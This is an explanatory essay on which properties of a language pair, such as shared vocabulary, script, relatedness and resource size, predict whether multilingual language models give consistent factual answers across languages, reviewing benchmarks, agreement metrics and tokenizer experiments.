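# Which Properties of a Language Pair Predict Shared Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models

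## How a model can know a fact in one language and miss it in another

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained to predict text in many languages. Its answers to the same factual question do not always match across those languages. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) had BLOOM-3b, an open model with three billion parameters, complete the same factual sentence in five languages. It was right in English, Spanish and Vietnamese but wrong in Greek and Hungarian. On another sentence, it made the same mistake in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, while its Greek and Hungarian answers again differed from those three.

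In this model, then, Spanish seems to have more in common with Vietnamese than with Greek. Cross-lingual consistency is the extent to which a model gives the same answer in two languages, right or wrong, and it varies a great deal between language pairs. Since about 2020, a small number of studies have tried to identify which properties of the two languages predict it.

One simple explanation is that the model was trained on very little Greek text. BLOOM does not officially support every language that Qi and colleagues tested, so this may well be part of the reason. It can hardly be the whole reason, because the same inconsistency appears in languages with plenty of text. In an example from *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency* (2024), GPT-3.5 was asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. It answered Paris Saint-Germain in English and Spanish, which was correct at the time,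 and Barcelona, his previous club, in Chinese and Japanese. Models can also fail in English when they succeed in another language. In an example from *Language Models’ Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), several models correctly answer "Saudi Arabia" in one language but get the same question wrong in English, Hindi and Swahili.

### Text, tokens and facts

During pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through a network, which gradually adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to get better at predicting missing or following words. The model picks up facts because they help it predict text. For example, text that mentions France and Paris together is easier to predict if the weights associate the two. Parametric knowledge is what a model can later recall from its weights, without a document in front of it. A multilingual model learns from a mix of text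 in many languages. Multilingual BERT (mBERT), the model behind most of the early results, learned from the 104 largest Wikipedias. A Spanish sentence about Paris and a Greek one appear separately in that text, with no label to connect them.

Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. A multilingual model normally has one tokenizer and one list of tokens for all its languages, and each token has the same learned vector of numbers in every language. If a company's name has the same tokens in Spanish and English, training on Spanish text that contains the name changes vectors that English text also uses. Greek text that spells the name in Greek letters uses different tokens, and therefore different vectors.

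Spelling can also separate languages that share an alphabet. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) point out in *Multilingual LAMA* that "Hamburg" is one token in mBERT, while the French "Hambourg" is split into "Ham" and "bourg". Conversely, unrelated names can share a token. "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo", an example from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, both begin with the token "Ant", so a test that checks only the first token cannot distinguish the two cities.

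To test recall, researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). Each relation has a template in each language, and filling in the subject produces a question or a sentence with a gap. The Canada triple becomes "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:" in English and an equivalent question in Chinese. In an example from *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), Llama 2 fails to answer the Chinese question correctly.

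A triple is the same in every language except for the names in it. To answer in Greek from something it learned in Spanish, a model has to connect the Greek name of the subject with the Spanish one, and then produce the Greek name of the object. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested this on 12 open models and 17 languages. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the object of a fact between two languages, it rarely recalled the fact correctly in both. For objects, this is partly built into the test, since translation and recall both require the model to write the object's name. The result for subjects is more informative. Across language pairs, the correlation between translating subjects correctly and answering consistently was above 0.7 in the models tested. Matching the names is not enough, though, because some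 language pairs had good translation but poor consistency.

### Three routes to a right answer

Suppose a model trained on English and Persian is asked in Persian where Einstein died, and it picks Princeton. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, distinguish three ways in which this could have happened:

- **Direct reading.** The Persian training text contained the fact.
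- **Transfer.** The model learned the fact from English text, and it became available in Persian. English is then the source language and Persian the target language.
- **Guessing.** The model never had the fact, and found the answer from a shallow cue.

A typical cue is a name. If a person has a Persian name, an Iranian city is a good guess for their birthplace and will often beat randomly chosen alternatives. For Einstein, the same approach would more likely give Berlin, one of the wrong options in the researchers' example. They chose English and Persian as a hard case because the two languages share no script and virtually no vocabulary. After removing facts from the Persian text, they found very little transfer.

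Models guess facts correctly often enough to matter. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, took facts that mBERT had answered correctly in some language and searched that language's Wikipedia, the model's training text, for passages containing both subject and object. If there were none, they counted the fact as absent, and the model seemed unlikely to have read it directly in that language. Many absent facts were easy to guess. In some, the question contained the answer, as with "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega". In others, a name suggested the answer, as with "The native language of Go Hyeon-jeong is Korean". In a shorter version of the study from 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported that the first kind made up 25.8% of absent but correct facts, averaged over languages, and the second 22.0%.

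That leaves 52.2% with neither cue, such as "Crime & Punishment originally aired on NBC". These are the best candidates for transfer, but I would not treat the figure as a measure of transfer, because an exact-string search misses facts written with a different spelling or a pronoun, and rule-based sorting will miss some cues.

All three routes can produce the same scores. If a model answers all three of those questions correctly in both Spanish and Greek, the two languages will look close even if no knowledge passed between them. The Sega answer needs no knowledge of the company, and the second needs only familiarity with Korean names. The NBC answer does need knowledge, but the model may have learned the fact separately from Spanish and Greek text. In that case, a model trained without the Spanish text would still answer correctly in Greek.

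Agreement also leaves open how the model stores the fact. *Beneath the surface of consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and Abend, 2025) therefore measures consistent answers and shared internal representation separately. *Skill Issue* (2026) summarises earlier work, including that paper, as often finding that a model stores seemingly consistent knowledge twice. If two languages have Wikipedias about the same people and places, a model can agree across them because it learned the same facts separately from each. Whatever makes the two Wikipedias similar will then predict agreement without having helped any fact to transfer.

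### What could make two languages close

Researchers have proposed six main properties:

- **Vocabulary overlap** is the number of tokens that both languages use, as a share of those that either uses; shared tokens give the model common material to attach a fact to.
- **Script** is the writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari, and it limits how many tokens two languages can share at all.
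- **Genealogical relatedness** is closeness in the tree of language descent, and related languages tend to have many words in common.
- **Grammar**, such as word order and case marking, might matter if a model processes similarly built sentences in similar ways; the difference between two languages in such features is their typological distance.
- **Geography** might matter because people in neighbouring regions write about the same places, people and events.
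- **Resource size**, the amount of text in a language in the training data, affects how likely the model is to have met a fact in that language in the first place.

Geography and resource size probably matter mainly because they affect which facts the model reads directly in each language. Shared vocabulary could help the model transfer a fact from one language to another, but it could also help the model guess the answer from a familiar piece of a name.

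These properties tend to occur together. Russian and Ukrainian are neighbours, use the Cyrillic script and belong to the same branch of Slavic. Qi and colleagues give them a relatedness score of 0.8 out of 1 and a vocabulary overlap of 0.76 under BLOOM's tokenizer, and no other pair in BLOOM-3b was more consistent. We can't determine from this pair which property explains the consistency, and the same is true of English and Dutch. Pairs that are close in one respect and distant in another are more useful.

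| Language pair | Script | Descent | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian and Ukrainian | same | very close | neighbours |
| English and Dutch | same | close | near |
| German and Polish | same | distant branches of one family | neighbours |
| Hindi and Urdu | different | very close | neighbours |
| Spanish and Greek | different | distant branches of one family | same region of Europe |
| Indonesian and English | same | unrelated | far apart |

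Hindi and Urdu most clearly separate the effect of descent and grammar from that of shared tokens. Their everyday spoken forms are largely the same language, with nearly the same grammar, but Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script. Their agreement should be high if it depends on descent and grammar, but low if it depends on shared tokens.

Indonesian is an exception in the opposite direction. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, mBERT recalled 18.15% of facts in Indonesian, compared with 19.07% in English, and did better in Indonesian than in Italian, German or Spanish. These rates do not show that the model recalled the same facts in Indonesian and English. Qi and colleagues tested agreement between languages and found Vietnamese and Turkish remarkably consistent with English, French, Spanish and Catalan in all three models they compared. Vietnamese and Turkish are unrelated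 to the languages of western Europe, but both use the Latin script.

Even the closest language pair does not share every fact. BLOOM-3b correctly gave David Cameron's place of work as London in Russian, but gave Moscow in Ukrainian. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording of the two queries, whose vocabulary overlap was only 0.17, although the languages as a whole overlap heavily. This is one example and the explanation is a conjecture, but it suggests that the average for a whole language can differ greatly from the value for a single question.

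### The first measurements

Early work on factual recall in language models was almost entirely in English. In *X-FACTR*, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) wrote gap-filling sentences for 46 relations in 23 languages and used them to test three multilingual models, including mBERT. Accuracy was below 15% in languages with a lot of text, such as English and Spanish, and below 5% in some with little, such as Marathi and Yoruba.

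The overlap between languages was also small. Of the facts that mBERT got right in at least one language, it got half right in only one and 3% right in more than five. For most of that 3%, the subject's name contained the answer. English and Dutch overlapped the most. Of the facts that mBERT got right in either language, it got 34% right in both.

Jiang and colleagues suspected that the facts a model has in only one language are mostly facts that people write about in that language. In their example, mBERT was asked who developed the messaging service Tencent QQ, and it correctly answered "Tencent" in Chinese but wrongly answered "QQ" in English. The explanation is plausible, but the example is weaker than it looks because the developer's name is part of the product's name in both languages.

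A few months later, *Multilingual LAMA* extended the comparison to 53 languages by machine-translating the templates. Kassner and colleagues had mBERT rank only candidate answers of the right type, such as cities for a question about a city, so it could not answer with a year. Recall in 32 of the 53 languages was still below 60% of the English level on the same facts.

Kassner and colleagues also found that the language of the question biases the answer towards places where that language is spoken. For the template "X was created in", mBERT's most frequent answer was Germany in German, Italy in Italian and the Netherlands in Dutch, but Japan in English. This bias lowers agreement between languages even for facts the model has learned in neither. When they took a majority vote over all languages, accuracy rose from 35.0% for English alone to 41.1%, so mBERT could evidently retrieve some facts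 in other languages that it missed in English.

These early figures partly reflect tokenization rather than knowledge. Zhao and colleagues report that mBERT recalled 16.94% of facts in Italian and 1.34% in Japanese, although both languages have large Wikipedias. On answers that were a single token, it scored about 15% in both. There were 1,675 such answers in Italian but only 126 in Japanese, so mBERT had to produce a name from several tokens for nearly every Japanese question, which it did badly.

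Later models recall far more facts, but their recall still differs by language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that four open models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick, gave unstable answers across languages when repeatedly sampled for free-form answers. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and others, partly on facts with entries in the Wikipedia of every language tested. Having the models reason in the language of the question raised accuracy on those facts by 7 percentage points. Having them first consider where the fact came from, and then reason in a language of their choice, raised it by 16 points with the same amount of compute. At least some of the facts that these models miss in a language are therefore stored in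 their weights but not recalled when the question is asked in that language.

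## Measuring whether two languages agree

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions in Spanish and the same 100 in Greek. Each question falls into one of four groups, shown here with made-up counts:

| | Right in Greek | Wrong in Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Right in Spanish | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong in Spanish | 10 | 40 |

Correct-answer overlap is the number of questions the model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one. Here that is 30 out of 60, or 0.50. Jiang and colleagues used this score for mBERT. The joint score divides the same 30 questions by all 100, which gives 0.30. The transfer score is the share of facts the model recalls in a source language that it also recalls in the other language. It is 30 out of 50, or 0.60, from Spanish to Greek, and 30 out of 40, or 0.75, from Greek to Spanish.

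Researchers do not agree on these names. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) uses "consistency" for correct-answer overlap. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses "transfer score" for the joint score, and Diskind and colleagues use "knowledge transfer" for plain accuracy in the target language. With the counts above, a "transfer" result from Spanish to Greek could therefore be 0.60, 0.30 or 0.40.

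None of these scores measures how often the model gives the same wrong answer in both languages. On the 40 questions it gets wrong in both, its answers may match every time or never.

### Comparing whole rankings

Qi and colleagues designed RankC to count shared mistakes. For each question, the model scores a fixed list of candidate answers in each language, which puts the list in order. For every length *j*, P@*j* is the share of candidates that the top *j* places of the two lists have in common. The score for one question is a weighted average of these shares:

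$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \cdot P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

Here *N* is the number of candidates. Each weight is about 2.7 times the next one, so the top of the list counts most. RankC for a language pair is the average over all questions.

In their worked example, the question is the original language of *The Godfather*. The model's English ranking is Italian, English, Russian, and its Spanish ranking is Italian, Russian, English. Both first answers are wrong, but they match, so P@1 is 1. The top two answers have only Italian in common, so P@2 is 1/2. P@3 is 1, as it always is for the complete list. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88. If the Spanish ranking were English, Italian, Russian, it would differ from the English ranking only in the order of the first two answers, but the score would be only 0.33.

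RankC requires the same questions and candidates in every language. The test sets of Jiang and Kassner had more questions in some languages than in others, so the facts available for comparison varied by language pair. Qi and colleagues kept only the questions available in all languages and named the result BMLAMA. It has two versions, one with 6,792 questions in each of 17 languages, covering 41 relations, and one with 3,070 questions in each of 53 languages, covering 30 relations.

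A BMLAMA question has just under ten candidate answers on average. For "Steve Jobs worked for", they include Google and Nintendo, but also Germany, Berlin and Alexandria, which a model can rule out without knowing anything about Jobs. Oji and colleagues found that easy wrong answers inflate apparent transfer. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge a source of bias in the facts, which are likely to be more relevant to the Western world.

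RankC scores depend heavily on the number of candidates and on the weights, so they are hard to interpret without knowing both. Two random rankings score 0.47 on average with three candidates, but 0.16 with ten. Qi and colleagues also tried weights that fall more slowly, but chose the steep ones because they made the most consistent pairs stand out best in a chart. With linearly falling weights, two random rankings of ten candidates would score 0.37 on average.

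### Facts tied to one language

Most BMLAMA facts could have appeared in a model's training data in many languages, so high agreement on BMLAMA is weak evidence that knowledge transfers between languages. Three newer test sets are designed to control which language a model learned a fact from.

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built the test set ECLeKTic from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German. They sampled 100 such articles per language, leaving out very short and rarely viewed ones, and had Gemini write a question from each. Human annotators discarded unsuitable questions and added missing context, such as specifying the Israeli version of the television series *Survivor*. The 384 remaining questions exist in all 12 languages. Models answer in their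 own words, and another model grades the answers using the relevant passage.

The design rests on the assumption that if Wikipedia has no article on a subject in some language, the model has read little about it in that language. This is plausible on average, but nobody outside the companies that make closed models can check it for those models. An example from Piratla and colleagues gives some support. The place name Pavagadh appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, yet the question about it gets a correct answer in almost every language.

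Results for single language pairs need more caution because some are based on very few questions. Goldman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred 100% of facts from German to Indonesian, but only 16 questions have German as their source, so this figure covers at most 16 facts. The lowest figure, 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese, covers at most 28.

MultiLoKo has 500 questions in each of 31 languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev had native speakers write them from frequently visited Wikipedia pages in their language, after annotators had screened out globally known topics. Translators then put the non-English questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages. Researchers can therefore use the questions written in English to compare any two languages, but can use those written in Farsi, for example, only to compare Farsi with English.

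MultiLoKo counts an answer as correct if it exactly matches a reference answer after some automatic clean-up, so format errors can look like ignorance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 4.8% on the English questions because the scoring program could not parse its answers. For the other models, Hupkes and Bogoychev compared accuracy on local questions in their original language with accuracy on the same questions in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash did 6.1 points better in the original language and GPT-4o did 3.1 points better, although models are generally stronger in English.

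Both test sets use Wikipedia as a guide to what a model was probably trained on. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCLKTBench*, instead taught models new facts. They collected films, music videos and sports matches from at least six months after the end of a model's training data, and dropped any that the model already recognised. They then trained the model on documents about the rest in one of five languages (English, French, Spanish, Japanese or Mandarin) and tested it in all five.

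This largely rules out the possibility that the model learned the facts by reading them in the target language. Correct answers there can still come from guessing, so Guo and colleagues go too far when they conclude that all of them must come from transfer. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and an informed guess more often. For example, one question asks which theme recurs in a song's lyrics, and "love and longing" is one of the options.

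ECLeKTic scores have risen since the first tests, in which Gemini 2.0 Pro had a joint score of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%. Piratla and colleagues report these results for later models:

| Model | Right in source language (%) | Right in target languages (%) | Right in both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.9 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 | 49.0 | 40.2 |
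| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 | 30.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1 | 36.3 | 29.0 |

Dividing the last column by the first gives transfer scores of about 79% for GPT-5 and 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Open reasoning models do less well. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) reports plain accuracy of 28.3% for Qwen3-235B and 20.6% for GPT-OSS-120B over all ECLeKTic questions.

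In the original MultiLoKo tests, the highest correct-answer overlap was 0.46, for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. Piratla and colleagues later used only the questions written in English and their translations, and found joint scores of 65.2% for GPT-5 and 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two sets of results are not comparable because they use different scores and questions.

Guo and colleagues tested six open models on LiveCLKTBench. Transfer scores ranged from 56.7% for OLMo 2 7B to 74.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. If a model guesses at random whenever transfer fails, the real transfer rates are about 42% and 66%. All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well score higher.

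### How much agreement accuracy produces by itself

Qi and colleagues present RankC as a measure of consistency that is independent of accuracy. As evidence, they use it to identify seven language pairs whose consistency correct-answer overlap had underrated because the model was weak in one of the two languages. RankC does give credit for shared mistakes, but it also heavily rewards a model for being right in both languages, since the two answers then match.

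With ten candidates, the first rank has a weight of 0.63, so a question scores at most 0.37 if the two languages' first answers don't match. If they do, it scores at least 0.79, however much the rest of the rankings differ, because a shared first answer also counts toward the overlap at every later rank. RankC therefore mainly measures how often the first answers match, and high accuracy in both languages is enough to make them match.

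A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that being right in one language makes the model no more likely to be right in the other, and that its wrong answers are random. The two languages then share nothing, but the expected scores still vary a great deal:

| Accuracy in the two languages | RankC, ten candidates | Correct-answer overlap | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
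| 90% and 30% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 into the weaker language, 0.90 into the stronger |
| 90% and 90% | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

If accuracy is *p* in both languages and correctness in one is independent of correctness in the other, the model answers a fraction *p*² of the questions correctly in both and 2*p* − *p*² in at least one. The overlap is the ratio of these fractions, *p*/(2 − *p*).

A correlation between relatedness and RankC across language pairs could partly reflect the amount of training text. Models have read a lot of English, French, German and Spanish, and answer relatively well in all four, so their answers in these languages would agree even if they had learned every fact separately in each. These languages are also related, use the Latin script and come from neighbouring countries. Two closely related languages with little text would score low because models would answer less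 accurately in both.

The transfer score has a similar problem with direction. Without any sharing, it equals the model's accuracy in the target language, so it is higher when the target is a strong language than when it is a weak one. Guo and colleagues often found lower transfer from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English. Knowledge may transfer more easily into English, or the models may be better at answering questions in English.

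Published results also show a link between accuracy and agreement. Qi and colleagues report mean accuracy and mean RankC for nine models, from BLOOM-560m to mT5-large, and the models rank in the same order on both. In the MultiLoKo tests, correct-answer overlap ranges from 0.08 for a model with accuracy below 3% to 0.46 for the two most accurate models.

At low accuracy, though, accuracy alone contributes little to RankC. From BLOOM-560m to BLOOM-3b, mean accuracy rises from 21.1% to 26.0%. The simple model predicts that RankC will rise by about one point, and RankC rises by two. Treating RankC as independent of accuracy was a tolerable approximation for comparing averages across the models that Qi and colleagues tested, but it would be a poor one for a model that gets most answers right in some languages and few in others.

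Real models also agree across languages more than the simple model predicts. At mT5-large's mean accuracy of 33.4%, the simple model predicts a RankC of about 0.20, but the observed mean is 0.32. For GPT-5 on ECLeKTic, multiplying the two accuracies gives an expected joint score of 38%, but the actual score is 51%.

The excess need not come from transfer, because some facts are easier than others in every language. Suppose a model gets 90% of well-known facts and 10% of obscure ones right in each of two languages, and the test has equal numbers of both. Accuracy is 50% in each language, so the simple model predicts an overlap of 0.33. The actual overlap would be 0.69, even if, within each group of facts, knowing a fact in one language made the model no more likely to know it in the other.

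### Allowing for accuracy

Diskind and colleagues faced this problem when they compared ways of prompting a model. Prompting it to reason in other languages made its answers more accurate and more consistent, and they wanted to know whether the gain in accuracy fully explained the gain in consistency.

They sorted pairs of answers to the same question in two languages into three groups: both right, one right, and both wrong. For each group, they measured how often the answers matched under ordinary prompting. They then applied these rates to the group sizes under the new prompts to estimate how often answers would match from accuracy alone. Under ordinary prompting, 49.8% of answer pairs matched. When the model reasoned in several languages and combined the results, 74.1% matched. The rate expected from accuracy alone was 68.1%, so higher accuracy explained about 18 of the 24 percentage points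 gained.

A researcher could use the same method on language pairs. They would pool the matching rates from all pairs, apply them to the group sizes for Spanish and Greek, and check whether those two languages agree more often than expected.

However, this correction can remove the evidence of transfer that a researcher is looking for. Two right answers almost always match, and a right and a wrong answer almost never do, so any surplus must come mainly from questions that the model gets wrong in both languages. If a fact transfers from Spanish and makes the Greek answer right, the question moves into the "both right" group, and the correction attributes the resulting agreement to accuracy. Being right in both languages is then a mediator, a step through which transfer produces agreement, and holding it fixed hides the transfer.

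The simple model above avoids this because it uses only the separate accuracy in each language. But it does not account for differences in difficulty, so it works best on groups of facts that are about equally well known.

Bandarkar and colleagues instead controlled for general language ability, which they measured with each model's score on Belebele. Each passage in this reading test contains the answer, so the model needs to understand the language but not recall any facts. This control accounts for a model's weak Greek without removing the agreement that transfer produces, but not for how much Greek text about a particular subject was in the training data.

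### Response variance

A model normally picks each token of its answer at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it may give different answers to the same question. This randomness adds noise to a score based on one written answer per language. RankC avoids this noise because it uses the probabilities directly.

Piratla and colleagues argue that this variance accounts for most of the gap between source and target languages. They distinguish two kinds of error. A target language is biased if the model's most probable answer differs from the one in the source language. It is unbiased if the most probable answer is the same but has a lower probability in the target language, so the model gives other answers more often.

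In their mathematical model, the unbiased case multiplies the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, by a factor below one. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and in the source language one has a probability of 90% while the other nine share the rest equally. Halving the logits in the target language lowers the favourite to 50% without changing the order of the answers. One sampled answer from each language would match about 46% of the time. If each language were sampled ten times, the most frequent answers would match more than 90% of the time. If the two languages had different favourites, taking more samples would make a match less likely, so repeated sampling can tell the two kinds of error apart.

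Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They converted the ECLeKTic answers into vectors that represent meaning, and compared the average source-language answer with the average over the 11 target languages. The two averages moved closer together as they included more answers. For about 90% of questions, the remaining distance was no larger than the typical distance between correct answers in different languages. They conclude that about 90% of the errors are unbiased.

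That figure probably overstates shared knowledge. Averaging over 11 languages can cancel out mistakes that point in different directions, and it hides bias in any single language. Closeness in meaning is also a loose standard. The researchers give a range of 30 years either side of the correct date, 1992, as an example of unbiased error, but a model that answers with that range has only a rough idea of the date.

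Questions whose answer is a year allow a stricter test, because an exact match is easy to check. They make up about 18% of ECLeKTic, or roughly 70 questions. Averaging ten answers reduced the accuracy gap between source and target languages enough that it was no longer statistically significant in three of four models. With so few questions, a moderate gap could easily have gone undetected.

The argument is also weaker for languages with less text. Piratla and colleagues tested another way to reduce variance, showing the model each question together with five translations. This raised GPT-5's joint score on ECLeKTic from 50.9% to 54.8%. But the score fell on questions that both came from and were asked in Hebrew or Indonesian, their two examples of lower-resource languages. On these questions, GPT-5 dropped from 46.6% to 31.0%, and GPT-5 mini from 26.8% to 14.6%. They caution that their analysis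 may apply only to languages that are well represented in the training data.

Variance still matters when comparing language pairs because it differs between languages. Bandarkar and colleagues found considerably more variance on individual questions in low-resource languages. If a model gives its most common answer only 60% of the time in one language, two of its answers in that language may match only about 40% of the time. Its answers are unlikely to match more often between that language and another in which they vary as much. Sampling several answers per language shows how high this limit on agreement is.

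Setting the sampling temperature to zero, as MultiLoKo and LiveCLKTBench do, is a poor substitute. The model then chooses the most probable next token every time, which does not always lead to the answer it would give most often. Asked when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, Gemini 2.5 Flash always answered 1986 at temperature zero. At the default temperature, its answers averaged 1991.7, close to the correct 1992.

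It is not yet clear why a model is less certain in one language than in another, but names seem to explain much of the difference. When Piratla and colleagues left the names in translated questions in their source-language form, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost through translation.

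## Shared vocabulary

Qi and colleagues found that vocabulary overlap correlated more strongly with agreement between languages than the other properties they compared. Researchers can also change the overlap in an experiment without changing the text, so there is some direct evidence on whether it causes the agreement.

### Computing the overlap

The calculation starts from parallel text, meaning the same sentences in every language, so that a difference in subject matter does not look like a difference in vocabulary. A researcher splits the sentences with the tokenizer of the model under study and lists the distinct tokens in each language. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two lists, the overlap is

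$$\frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

This is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

Take "Galileo was born in Italy" and its Spanish translation, "Galileo nació en Italia". A tokenizer that keeps words whole gives five English tokens and four Spanish ones. Only "Galileo" is on both lists, and there are eight different tokens in total, so the overlap is 1/8. Other tokenizers give different results for the same two sentences (ignoring spaces and capitals):

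| Tokenizer | Tokens in both | Tokens in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 1 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Splits "Ital-y" and "Ital-ia" | 2 | 9 | 0.22 |
| Single letters | 8 | 15 | 0.53 |

Splitting words into smaller pieces raises the overlap between two languages' vocabularies without making the languages more alike. This matters most for languages with little text. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that multilingual tokenizers often split words in these languages into very small pieces, which inflates their overlap with other languages.

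Measured overlap also depends on the text used. Qi and colleagues used Flores-200, about 2,000 sentences translated from English into 200 languages, and *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) applies the same formula to NTREX, a parallel text in 128 languages. Kallini and colleagues computed it on billions of tokens of web text and got 0.88 for English and Spanish, and 0.68 even for English and Chinese. In that much text, almost any token appears at least once in either language, for example in a quotation, and the formula counts a token that appears once the same as one that appears a million times. Overlap values from different texts or tokenizers are therefore not comparable.

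### How well it predicts agreement

Qi and colleagues compared overlap with RankC for every pair of 17 languages, which makes 136 pairs, and every pair of 53 languages, which makes 1,378. They did this for three open models with between 0.35 and 3 billion parameters. The table shows the correlations, where 1 would mean that all pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line:

| Model | 17 languages, Flores text | 53 languages, Flores text | 53 languages, test questions |
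|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-3b | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| mT5-large | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Based on the squared correlations, a linear fit on vocabulary overlap accounts for about a quarter of the variation in RankC between language pairs in the weakest case and over 60% in the strongest. Relatedness, grammar and geography all had clearly weaker correlations with RankC.

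The last column uses overlap measured on the BMLAMA questions themselves, which probably inflates the result. Overlap rises when two languages spell the candidate answers alike. RankC may rise too, even if the model has not learned the relevant fact, because a general tendency to rank a common name such as "London" highly then favours the same tokens in both languages. A test with different answers might not show the same agreement.

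Measuring overlap on Flores instead of on the test questions lowers the correlations by 0.07 to 0.09 with 53 languages. With 17 languages, the correlations hardly change from the 0.71 for mT5-large and 0.80 for XLM-RoBERTa-large obtained with the test questions. The inflation therefore seems modest. However, using Flores does not remove the underlying problem, because languages that share many tokens in general also tend to spell the candidate answers alike.

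Qi and colleagues suggest that the overlap on the particular question is what matters, but their evidence is a single example, a question about David Cameron's workplace, where the overlap between Russian and Ukrainian is 0.17. The text is so short that 0.17 could mean two shared tokens out of twelve, so a different spelling of one name would change the figure considerably. A proper test would check, across many questions in a single language pair, whether those with more overlap get matching answers more often.

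Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, repeated the comparison on four newer open models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B), using Flores text and pairs with English as the source language. The correlation averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models, much like the earlier results. It is not clear which outcome overlap was predicting, because the main text describes it as Qi and colleagues' consistency score but the appendix labels it cross-lingual accuracy.

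The appendix also covers 11 other source languages, and the strength of the relationship varies widely among them. Overlap explains about 69% of the variation for German and Spanish, 33% for English, and almost none for Japanese and Chinese. The figure for French is 99.5%, which is hard to believe and suggests that the estimates are noisy. Japanese shares few tokens with nearly all the other languages, so its overlap barely varies from pair to pair, which plausibly explains why overlap predicts so little for it.

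### What the overlap might stand for

In the plots by Blum and colleagues, languages such as Hebrew, which share almost no tokens with English, have low accuracy for most models, while Indonesian has high overlap and high accuracy. Besides English, six of their languages use the Latin script and five do not, so the correlation between overlap and agreement with English might reflect only a shared script. If agreement were high for the six and low for the five, overlap would still correlate strongly with it, even if the exact number of shared tokens made no difference.

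If the shared tokens themselves do matter, different kinds could have different effects. Some are names, like "Galileo". Some are words with a common origin and meaning, such as "actor" in English and Spanish. Others match by coincidence, such as "pie", which is Spanish for "foot", or are fragments, like the "Ant" in both "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo". The formula counts them all equally, but a shared name could help the model connect a fact to both languages, whereas a shared fragment could just as easily cause confusion.

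### Changing the overlap: language tasks

Kallini and colleagues trained 24 small bilingual models, four for each of six language pairs that included English. To remove overlap, they gave each shared token a new ID wherever it appeared in the second language. The text and how it was split into tokens stayed the same, but the model had to learn a separate vector for the token in each language.

Kallini and colleagues compared four models for each language pair. One kept all the shared tokens and another kept none. For the other two, they ranked the shared tokens by how similarly an existing model, XLM-R, represented them in the two languages. One of these models kept only the half with the most similar meanings, and the other kept only the half with the least similar.

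They then taught each model a task in English and tested it in the second language. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. These are the accuracies in the second language:

| Second language | All shared tokens | Similar meaning only | Different meaning only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75% | 74% | 75% | 43% |
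| German | 69% | 70% | 69% | 35% |
| Turkish | 49% | 56% | 52% | 38% |
| Chinese | 63% | 60% | 56% | 36% |
| Arabic | 61% | 61% | 49% | 33% |
| Swahili | 48% | 49% | 43% | 34% |

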